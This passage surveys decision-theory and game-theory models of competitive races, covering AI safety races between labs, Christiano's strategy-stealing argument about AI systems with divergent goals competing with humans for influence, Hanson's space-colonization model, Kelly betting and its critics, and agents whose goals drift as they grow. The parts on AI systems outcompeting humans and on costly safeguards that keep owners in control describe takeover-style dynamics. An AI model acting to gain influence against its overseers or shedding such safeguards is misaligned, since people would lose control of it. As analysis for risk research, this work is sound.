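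More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can change the winner. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. The warning about public knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to races where a narrow lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the American government did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

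Competitors may also be less inclined to race when they don't know what it takes to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that can either pause or race towards superintelligent AI at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A confident leader may race if it knows what capability it needs to win, but if it doesn't know, neither side can be sure of victory.

A large lead can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the agent that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let two states decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is not too far behind will gamble on one, and catching up then reduces the danger. Such a state resembles the poorer investor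 in Bell and Cover's contest, who has to risk everything for a chance of winning. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

These results are about how much risk an agent takes when it acts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms can go, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the leader is ahead of it. They can race at full speed or keep level with the threshold.

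Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Two racing firms then increase their profits by 10% a year, and two pacing firms by 5%. If the annual risk above the threshold is constant, there are three cases:

- Below 5% a year, pacing cannot last, because the extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk.
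- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable but racing is not. A leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle case, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead. Pacing therefore depends on each firm quickly detecting when the other speeds up, and Fudenberg and Koh show that it becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their progress. If the firms in the example discount profits at 30% a year, the formula implies that pacing can be sustained with a detection delay of a little under a year when the risk is 6%, and about six years when it is 9%. Knowing a rival's progress makes the firms more careful here because they can respond to it, whereas each team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues chooses its safety level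 only once.

Competitors can go further than revealing their progress by sharing the discoveries themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs racing from systems that automate programming to systems that surpass human scientists. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. Restraint by one lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

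Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. He also sets the strength of the competition to make the labs choose the assumed racing speed, so the model is not evidence that real labs have such a strong motive to race. Slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, the labs would just spend longer exposed to dangerous systems.

Leaders may not want to give their discoveries away for nothing. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some knowledge and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Whether the two can keep to it without outside enforcement depends on how far ahead the leader is.

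### When growth itself speeds up

A race can also arise without a prize or a deadline if larger agents grow at a faster rate. Under exponential growth, a late start reduces an agent's share of resources by a fixed amount. At a growth rate of 0.10 a year, an agent that starts a year after an equally able rival keeps 47.5% of their combined resources.

Now suppose the growth rate is proportional to the agent's size, so that an agent twice as large grows twice as fast. If *x* is its size and it starts at 1 with a growth rate of *g*, then after *t* years

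x = 1/(1 − gt).

With *g* at 0.10, the agent doubles in five years, reaches 10 after nine and 100 after 9.9, and would become infinite after ten. A rival that starts one year late follows the same curve a year later. The ratio between them is 1 plus one year divided by the time the leader has left:

| Time left for the leader | Leader's size relative to late starter's | Late starter's share |
|---|---|---|
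| 9 years | 1.11 | 47% |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 45% |
| 1 year | 2 | 33% |
| 5 weeks | 11 | 8% |
| 4 days | 92 | 1% |

For the first few years, the loss from the delay is about as large as it would be under exponential growth. Nearly all of the loss comes at the end, so an agent that judged the total by its early experience would greatly underestimate it.

A delay can still help the agent if it uses the time well. If it spends the first year on research that raises *g* from 0.10 to 0.12, its resources would become infinite after about 9.3 years, and the hasty rival would be left behind. If the research raises *g* only to 0.11, the agent needs just over ten years and loses almost everything. The break-even point is about 0.111. Under exponential growth, an improvement to 0.11 would put the careful agent ahead after 11 years and let it take over in the long run.

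Growth in Gan's scenario also speeds up, because better AI models help with AI research. At full speed, a lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability index and 3 months to cover the second. A lab three months behind on the same schedule would be only halfway when the leader finished.

No agent can grow without limit, so the lasting harm from a delay depends on what stops the growth. If each agent has its own ceiling, the late starter reaches it a year later and ends up equal. If both compete for the same limited supply of something, such as land or customers, the leader may have taken nearly all of it before the late starter begins to grow quickly.

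## Growing first and correcting later

In most of the cases so far, caution has slowed an agent's growth because the agent was careful while its rivals were growing. The agent might avoid this slowdown by first copying the fastest strategy it can find, and examining its beliefs and goals once it is secure.

An agent can put off correcting its goals more safely than correcting its methods. A wrong belief about the odds reduces growth from the first bet, but being wrong about what the resources are for may do no harm while the agent is only gathering them, just as a businessman can get rich before he decides which charity to support.

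### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made this idea more precise. He considers people competing with AI systems that have different goals. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it.

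The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

Christiano builds on the researcher Jessica Taylor's symmetry argument. Suppose the AI systems control 1% of all resources and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 equal groups and each group copies the AI systems' strategy, there are 100 identical competitors. Each can expect a hundredth of the final influence, so people can expect 99% of it. The argument works only if total influence stays the same whatever the competitors do.

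Christiano lists eleven exceptions. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on his essay, sorts several of them by cause, and most of the eleven fit under four headings:

- Some goals are easier to pursue. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and easier to unite people around simple goals.
- Some agents have weaknesses that others lack. People who want to decide later what they value have to survive until then, and may lose their goals to someone persuasive in the meantime.
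- The total can change. An agent may threaten to destroy things of value, or may be readier than others to risk a disaster.
- Some agents care less about the distant future, so they invest less in influencing it.

Christiano thinks the last of these gives the more far-sighted side only a one-time advantage. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and one spends half of its resources on the present. That side then has a third of the remaining resources to compete for the future, and it keeps that share if both sides grow equally fast. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value.

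*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, another forum comment, uses a small game to show how much a changing total matters. Players A and B each assign a value of 3 to winning and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. A assigns 2 to a win by B, but B assigns 0 to a win by A. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

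B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, although it has the same button as B and the first chance to use it. A could copy B's strategy, but it has more to lose from a disaster.

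Dai also pointed out that people who make mistakes may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. This is a serious problem for an agent that doubts its own reasoning, because it needs sound judgement to tell which strategy is fastest.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Even an agent that can copy the fastest strategy may find that it uses up whatever the agent was hoping to enjoy later. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled an extreme case, the colonization of space. He describes space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. Colonists send out "seeds", craft that can start a new colony. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there gets it. Technology no longer improves, and colonists differ in what they want. The process then runs as follows:

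1. A seed lands and builds up resources, quickly at first and then more slowly.
2. When growth slows, the colony spends nearly everything on new seeds, most of which fail on the way.
3. Suppose that more than one seed per colony survives on average. Some colonists can then accept fewer survivors in exchange for more speed, and their descendants pull ahead of the rest.
4. This continues until no colony at the frontier can go any faster without dying out. On average, exactly one seed from each colony then survives to found another.

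Colonists at the frontier will spend heavily on sturdier seeds. Suppose a seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving its journey. If a stronger shield halves the risk at every point, the chance rises to its square root, one in a million. A million shielded seeds would then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

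The frontier uses up whatever supports rapid growth. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that take a long time to exploit, possibly including most starlight, remain untouched, along with a few oases that no seed reached. Colonists who fall behind have inherited the preferences of colonists at the frontier, so they spend what they have trying to catch up instead of settling down to use what remains.

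His later account is more encouraging for an agent that plans to grow first. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson notes that a colony can occasionally leave a few settlers behind with little loss of speed, so competition at the frontier selects against this "only weakly". The settlers can develop the oasis and its deserted neighbours, and even a moderately developed oasis takes fewer resources to defend than to conquer. Long after the frontier has passed, each type's share of a region depends on how common it was at the frontier and how often it left settlers. If two types were equally common there, but one left settlers at every oasis and the other at one in a hundred, the first would end up with about 99% of the region.

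A small loss of speed also matters less if the race is short. Suppose that carrying instructions to stop and reflect at the end slows an agent's seeds by one part in a billion. After ten billion light-years, they are ten light-years behind, a little over twice the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. In an endless universe, even this agent would eventually lose almost everything. But because our universe is expanding, agents can reach only the nearest few billion light-years, so the race ends before such a small handicap matters much.

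The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's many short hops, which give selection many chances to act, with long-range settlement in only a few generations. Hanson makes only a modest claim for his forecast, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

### Can goodness compete?

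In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two dangers in such a race. One is waste that every competitor would prefer to avoid, as when they all use up resources only because the others do. They can prevent this by agreeing to slow down, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

He worries more about rivals that do not want to avoid the waste. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would refuse, since no paperclips would be left. It could agree with similar agents to slow down, but it has nothing to offer the locusts, because they like what they are doing.

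Locusts are an extreme case, and an agent's rivals may have milder advantages. Some are willing to lie, and some don't care whether their descendants share their goals, so they don't work to ensure it. Carlsmith adds that less reflective or less cautious agents may have an edge even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. Suppose the fastest strategy causes great suffering. An agent that stops to think about this may reject the strategy and lose to one that would also have rejected it but didn't stop to think. A reflective agent can keep up by postponing its reflection, but then it causes the suffering too.

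Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least for locusts, although he fears the tyranny and stagnation they could bring. He also concedes that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival would beat good values, even though real competition may never produce a locust.

In the LessWrong discussion of the talk, one commenter doubted that locusts would burn much of the galaxy's resources. He thought it about 80% likely that space favours defence, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with relatively few resources of their own. On that estimate, leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. He argued that because space is so large, an attacker has to use far more resources to send weapons than a defender uses to stop them. But he acknowledged that the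 most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge.

The 20% figure is based on the assumption that locusts take nothing if defence requires few resources, and everything otherwise. It also excludes vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state, which would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause this, but treated it as a separate problem.

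Even defence that takes few resources does not help an agent that arrives late. According to another comment, a race to launch probes could put those who want to reflect at a disadvantage. Suppose that careful agents, because they reflect, lose 30% of all resources to locusts if defence takes few resources, and 100% otherwise. With an 80% chance that defence takes few resources, the expected loss is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100%, or 44%. This is a reason to defer reflection, provided that the agent can still correct itself after the race.

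### Mistakes that cannot wait

An agent that defers correction keeps the growth it would have lost by studying early, but risks a mistake it cannot undo. Suppose its growth rate is 0.10 a year, and a year of study would prevent a mistake as harmful as the firm's choice of the wrong product design, which lowered log resources by 2. By the break-even rule for checking, deferring correction is better only if the chance of the mistake is below 0.10/2, or 5%. No amount of extra growth can make up for a mistake that ruins the agent.

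Letting colonists leave is a mistake of this kind. In a March 1998 email to Dai, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch those who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. This follows from the model, in which one seed per colony survives on average at the frontier's speed, so a faster pursuer must expect fewer survivors. If the pursuer averages one survivor for every two colonies, its fleet halves at each stage, and it has to start with about a thousand ships to have one left after ten stages.

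This is worse when defence takes few resources, because it protects an agent's mistakes as well as its gains. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that nobody could then use force to stop a distant settlement that turned out to cause terrible suffering.

Hanson's two accounts together suggest that an agent wanting to settle its goals before anyone leaves must make such corrections while it is growing fast, when a pause would set it back most, or persuade everyone to wait as growth slows. While the home system is growing rapidly, it can use its greater wealth and better technology to overtake anyone who leaves early. It loses this power as growth slows, which is also when, under the fastest strategy, seed launches begin in earnest.

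### Keeping the ability to correct

An agent can correct its goals later only if it still wants to. Carlsmith notes that competition favors agents that come to want growth for its own sake. Growth may therefore gradually replace the goals it was supposed to serve. Errors in self-modification could have the same effect.

Suppose that in each generation of colonies, 1% lose the intention to stop and reflect. After 100 generations, 37% of the original lines still have it. If the lines that lose it also multiply 1% faster per generation, the lines that keep it make up about 24% of the total after 100 generations, compared with about 95% after five. Error-correcting codes can make accidental changes to stored instructions extremely rare, but they don't prevent an agent from reinterpreting its instructions or deciding to replace them.

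Keeping the instructions also takes fewer resources than keeping the ability to carry them out. To carry them out, an agent may need independent advisers, records of its original reasons, and a way to overrule the parts of itself that have grown powerful. In reply to Dai, Christiano described an owner who tells an AI to make money and then to keep the owner in control of the company and its profits. A rival AI that doesn't have to keep its owner in control has less work to do.

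If these safeguards use 0.5% of the agent's resources each year, it loses as much growth in 20 years as it would have lost by studying for one year at the start. After 200 years, it has about 37% as much as an otherwise identical rival without them. The agent can save resources by keeping fewer safeguards, but then it is less likely to notice or repair a mistake.

It also has to recognize when that time has come. If defence takes few resources, an agent can hold what it has and begin to reflect while others are still expanding, but if defence takes many, it has to keep building weapons for as long as a hostile rival does. Carlsmith points out that locusts would never agree to stop, so an agent that waits until it is safe from them may never begin to reflect.

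## What an agent should want: expected resources, growth or survival

Competition can remove an agent that has made no mistake by its own standards, like the well-informed trader that lost to a thriftier rival. Selection determines which agents end up with the resources, but how an agent should act depends on what it wants those resources for.

The economist Paul Samuelson made this point in a 1979 paper, reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011). He conceded that someone who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he does if both play long enough. He still declined to do the same because it did not suit his taste for risk.

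### Samuelson's objection

An agent that maximizes growth acts as if its utility were the logarithm of its resources. It values every doubling equally, so it is indifferent to a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving everything it owns (Dubach, 2026, *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*). Most people would turn that bet down. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, Samuelson (1971) rejected the belief that maximizing growth over a long sequence of bets is at least approximately right even for agents with other utility functions.

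To see how much the choice of utility matters, suppose an agent's utility from resources *w* is

u(w) = w^(1−η)/(1 − η),

where η measures its aversion to risk. At η = 0 the agent values resources linearly, so a thousand units are worth exactly a thousand times as much as one. As η approaches 1, its choices approach those of an agent with logarithmic utility. For an even-money bet with probability *p* of winning, the best stake *f* satisfies

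((1 + f)/(1 − f))^η = p/(1 − p).

With a 60% chance of winning, this gives:

| Risk aversion (η) | Stake | Growth rate per round | Rise in expected resources per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | minus infinity | 20% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 20% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

All five agents know the odds and calculate correctly. They stake different amounts because they want different things, and the number of rounds left does not affect their stakes. In Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, Samuelson illustrated this with his own marriage. Suppose he maximizes growth while his more cautious wife behaves like the agent with η = 2. If returns are purely random, each should keep the same share of wealth in stocks at 60 as at 30, though his share should be larger than hers.

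Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the growth rule but accepts this objection, adding that the rule's supporters never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a growth maximizer can do badly over a long run of good bets. He simulated bettors who each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets that returned 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. Full Kelly finished with a median of 17,269 and half Kelly with 8,043. But full Kelly lost at least half of the starting money in 84 of 1,000 runs, compared with 10 for half Kelly, and its worst run ended with 18. Someone who needs the money for retirement could reasonably choose half Kelly even if they trusted the odds completely.

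### Double or nothing

The linear agent stakes everything on any favourable bet, because each extra unit staked raises its expected resources. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* presents this as the problem Kelly started from. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth bets all of it on one horse and is ruined the first time that horse loses.

Here is how the linear agent and a Kelly bettor fare if both start with 1 unit and bet repeatedly at even money with a 60% chance of winning:

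| Rounds | Chance that the linear agent has anything | Its expected resources | Kelly bettor's expected resources | Kelly bettor's typical resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.2 | 1.04 | – |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 38 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1 in 120 billion | 9,100 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

After 50 rounds, the linear agent is almost certainly broke. It expected this and accepted it for a tiny chance of about a quadrillion units. Some people endorse such bets. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would repeatedly play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it. His conditions were that the new Earths be real and separate and that the game eventually end. Ten rounds would give a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths and would otherwise leave none.

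His condition that the game must end matters because without a last round, the linear agent has no best plan. Playing one more round before stopping always raises its expected resources, but never stopping leads to certain ruin. Linear utility is also hard to defend for very large amounts, because few goals can use a quadrillion units as effectively as the first thousand.

### Planning for unlikely runs

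Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why an agent may plan for unlikely outcomes even over a long series of coin tosses. The law of large numbers seems to support the growth rule, because a coin with a 60% chance of heads will land heads close to 60% of the time in a long series. Runs with an unusual share of heads become exponentially rarer as the series gets longer, but their effect on the agent's resources also grows exponentially, and this growth can outweigh their rarity.

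For the agent with η = 0.5, nearly all the expected utility comes from runs in which about 69% of tosses land heads. For the agent with η = 2, the runs that affect expected utility most have about 55% heads, because losses in those runs lower its utility so much. Eden and colleagues show that each agent places the Kelly bet for the frequency that dominates its expected utility, so these two stake 38% and 10%. The typical frequency of 60% determines the bet only when utility is logarithmic.

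The second, risk-averse agent therefore bets exactly like a growth maximizer that has lowered its estimate from 60% to 55% out of self-doubt. Once both have strong evidence that the chance is 60%, the growth maximizer will raise its stake to 20%, while the risk-averse agent will stay at 10%.

Doubt about the odds can also affect agents differently depending on what they want. Demski's argument that only the average probability matters depends on the agent wanting growth. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is fixed but could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, with an average of 0.60, and an agent must choose one stake for a very long series. A growth maximizer still stakes 20%. According to the formula from Eden and colleagues, a cautious agent with η = 2 should stake only about 5%, as if the chance were certainly 0.55, because the worst odds dominate its calculation over so many rounds. By the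 same formula, a bolder agent with η = 0.5 should stake about 55%, as if the chance were certainly 0.65, because the best odds dominate its calculation.

Eden and colleagues conclude that, if the horizon is long enough, these agents will not give up even a tiny fraction of their growth rate for a perfect forecast of how often the coin will land heads (though not of when), because they already bet on the frequency that matters most to them. They might still make a large one-time payment for it. The forecast can be worth permanently slower growth to an agent that both fears ruin and hopes for unlimited wealth, but only if it cannot divide its resources between a bold fund and a careful one.

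### The ergodicity argument

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists were wrong to average over possible outcomes. His example is the gamble described earlier, in which a fair coin decides whether a gambler gains 50% or loses 40% each round. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but a gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round. A process is *ergodic* if its expected value equals the average one participant experiences over time, so this gamble is not ergodic.

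In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou propose that agents maximize the long-term growth rate of their own wealth. This leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and the same choices as linear utility when an agent repeatedly wins or loses fixed sums. On this view, people with the same tastes can behave differently because they face different kinds of gamble. Peters had earlier argued in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that "the arbitrariness of utility can be abused to justify reckless behaviour".

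Meder and colleagues tested the idea on people. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that participants' choices fitted roughly linear utility when gambles added or subtracted money, and roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied it. Critics replied that the two kinds of gamble also differed in how hard the probabilities were to work out, which could have caused some of the change in fitted utility.

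*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the growth rule with standard theory for an investor who divides money between a stock and a safe asset. If the stock's expected return exceeds the safe one by *m* and its volatility is σ, the best fraction of wealth to put in the stock is m/(γσ²), where γ is the investor's risk aversion. The growth rule always sets γ to 1. With an extra return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, everyone should borrow and put 125% of their wealth in the stock under the growth rule. An investor with a γ of 2.5 would want 50%.

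Toda grants that this mismatch will not persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility. His main complaint is that the growth rule yields few testable predictions and cannot solve ordinary problems, such as how much to spend and invest at each stage of life. But he admits that the stock example is a testable prediction, so "pseudoscience" seems too strong. A more serious gap is that the growth rule doesn't specify when to use the resources.

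Doctor, Wakker and Wang object that the growth rule can be absurd for a single decision. Suppose an agent must choose between losing 99% of its wealth for certain and a gamble that will double its wealth, except for a one in a billion chance of losing everything. An agent following the growth rule takes the certain loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This may make sense if the agent will face the same choice billions of times, but it makes little sense if the agent will face it only once.

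Peters correctly describes what will almost certainly happen to a lone agent that repeats a gamble for long enough. This is a good reason to doubt advice based on expected wealth, since most people do not value wealth linearly. But it does not show that an agent with linear values is wrong, because that agent already accepts near-certain ruin for a rare success. Peters is also right that an expected value describes a crowd of parallel gamblers, though some agents resemble such a crowd.

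### Independent and shared risk

Evolutionary theorists have studied this case because a type of animal consists of many individuals taking similar risks. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that in a changing environment natural selection favours a type that is less averse to independent risks, which each individual runs separately, than to risks that all individuals share. The underlying result, which *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) traces to Lewontin and Cohen in 1969, is that a population grows faster when risks are independent than when they are shared, provided each individual faces the same odds either way.

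Suppose an agent consists of copies that each bet everything on heads, using a coin with a 60% chance of heads. A copy that wins splits into two, and a copy that loses disappears.

- If each copy tosses its own coin, a large population grows by a steady 20% a round. A line that starts with a single copy dies out two times in three, but one that starts with ten copies dies out less than 2% of the time.
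- If one coin decides for all of them, the population doubles with every head and disappears at the first tail. It has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds, whether it starts with one copy or a million.

The bold noise traders described earlier also had independent coins, yet their group still lost almost everything. Each successful trader kept betting most of its fortune on one coin, so the group's wealth came to depend on fewer and fewer people. Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022) show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that such wealth becomes concentrated in an exponentially shrinking fraction of the population. Copies that split avoid this concentration because each new copy takes its own risk.

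Copies that share one coin can still protect the group by betting on different sides. If 60% of them stake everything on heads and 40% on tails, the population grows by 20% after a head and shrinks by 20% after a tail. The population changes just as a Kelly bettor's resources do, even though every copy risks its existence. Biologists call a similar division of risks in nature bet-hedging.

The same reasoning applies to people who pool their efforts. A donor who provides a thousandth of a charity's funds can stake the whole donation on a favourable bet, because the charity then risks only 0.1% of its money. If most of its donors make the same bet, the charity risks most of its money, although each donor may feel no bolder.

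Shared risks are not always worse than independent ones. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, explain that the difference disappears in a model where births happen continuously and luck changes only the birth rate. The effects of good and bad years on the logarithm of the population then add up, so the population grows at the average rate whether luck is shared or independent. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, which introduced this model, treats natural disasters separately because they cut the population suddenly. An agent with many copies should therefore worry most about sudden losses that hit all of them.

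Heller and Robson add that a population grows faster still if offspring inherit their parents' birth rates. In their example, an individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and otherwise has no offspring, so the average rate is 0.5%. If offspring keep their parent's rate and each individual draws a new one about once a century, the population grows by at least 4% a year, because families with the high rate come to make up most of it. A group can gain in the same way by trying many methods and copying the successful ones, although the copies also inherit any hidden faults.

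### A fast agent and a slow one

Suppose a fast agent doubles its resources every month, with a 2% chance each time of corrupting its goals. A slow agent doubles every two months, with a 0.1% chance each time. A corrupted agent keeps growing but no longer wants what it originally wanted. After 24 months:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, starting from 1 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| Chance that its goals are intact | 62% | 99% |
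| Expected resources serving its original goals | 10.3 million | 4,047 |

The fast agent is 4,096 times larger than the slow one. If the agents are alone, which path is better depends on their original goals. An agent that values resources linearly should take the fast path, since it expects about 2,500 times as much for its original purposes. An agent that needs only 1,000 units should take the slow path. It reaches its target after 20 months with a 99% chance of still having its original goal, compared with 82% after 10 months on the fast path. But if it needs the resources within a year, it will have only 64 units on the slow path.

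For an agent with logarithmic utility, the better path depends on how bad it considers corruption. The fast path is better if it considers corruption no worse than falling back to the 1 unit it started with, but the slow path is better if it considers corruption worse than being left with about 1/230 of a unit. An agent whose corrupted successor would work against its original goals could easily consider corruption that bad.

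An agent's success in competition does not depend on whether its goals are intact. If one agent in a hundred takes the fast path, it holds about 98% of all resources after two years either way. If many agents take it, about 38% of the resources they hold after two years serve goals that none of them started with. After ten years, the share is 91%.

Each agent may still have good reason to join the race. Suppose two agents want opposite things, so each cares only about the share of their joint resources that serves its own original goals. They start equal, and each can expect the following share after 24 months:

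| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is slow | 49% | 0.02% |
| Agent is fast | 62% | 31% |

Each agent does better by going fast, whatever the other does. But if both go fast, each ends up with 31%, instead of the 49% each would get if both went slow, and the remaining 38% goes to corrupted goals. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from an agreement to go slow if each could verify that the other was keeping to it.

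Now suppose that errors destroy an agent instead of corrupting it. A fast agent has a 38% chance of being destroyed within 24 months. If ten agents take the fast path and their errors are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about one in 14,000. Someone looking at the agents afterwards would almost certainly find a fast one far ahead of every slow one, and might conclude that speed was safe. An owner of all ten could sensibly choose the fast path, but any one of them that mainly wanted to survive should refuse it.

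The owner's reasoning fails if all the risk comes from a flaw the ten agents share, because the chance of losing all of them is then 38%, the same as for a single agent. If only a tenth of the monthly risk, or 0.2 percentage points, comes from a shared flaw, the chance of losing all ten still rises to about 4.7%. The owner should check for shared flaws first, or build the agents differently from one another.

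### Which goals make humility rational

An agent benefits from smaller stakes if losing resources lowers its utility more than gaining the same amount raises it. This is true of a growth maximizer and of any agent that is more risk-averse. An agent with linear utility gains nothing by staking less on a favourable bet, however many rounds remain. But because it stakes so much, it has a strong reason to check its beliefs.

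Suppose an agent can make one even-money bet on heads with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. Without more information, neither a linear agent nor a growth maximizer expects to gain anything by betting. If a test reveals the true chance, the linear agent stakes everything when it is 0.6 and nothing when it is 0.4, so its expected resources rise by 10%. It would therefore give up at most about 9% of its resources for the test. The growth maximizer would stake only 20% when the chance is 0.6, so it would give up at most about 1%.

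Any agent that cares what happens to its resources after it modifies itself has reason to check its modifications. How much growth it should give up for these checks depends on whether more resources can make up for a greater chance of corrupted goals. They often can if the agent has linear utility, as in the fast agent's case. An agent with a limited goal has the strongest reason to be humble, because it gains nothing from resources beyond what it needs, so they can't make up for the risk. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which wants exactly 32 paperclips, could use nearly all its resources for checking.

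A limited goal does not make an agent safe from competition. The slow agent's 4,096 units are enough for its purposes only if a rival with 16.8 million cannot take them. If defence takes few resources, the agent can ignore its rival's growth and keep its goals. Otherwise it has to care about its relative size, even though it has no other use for the extra resources.
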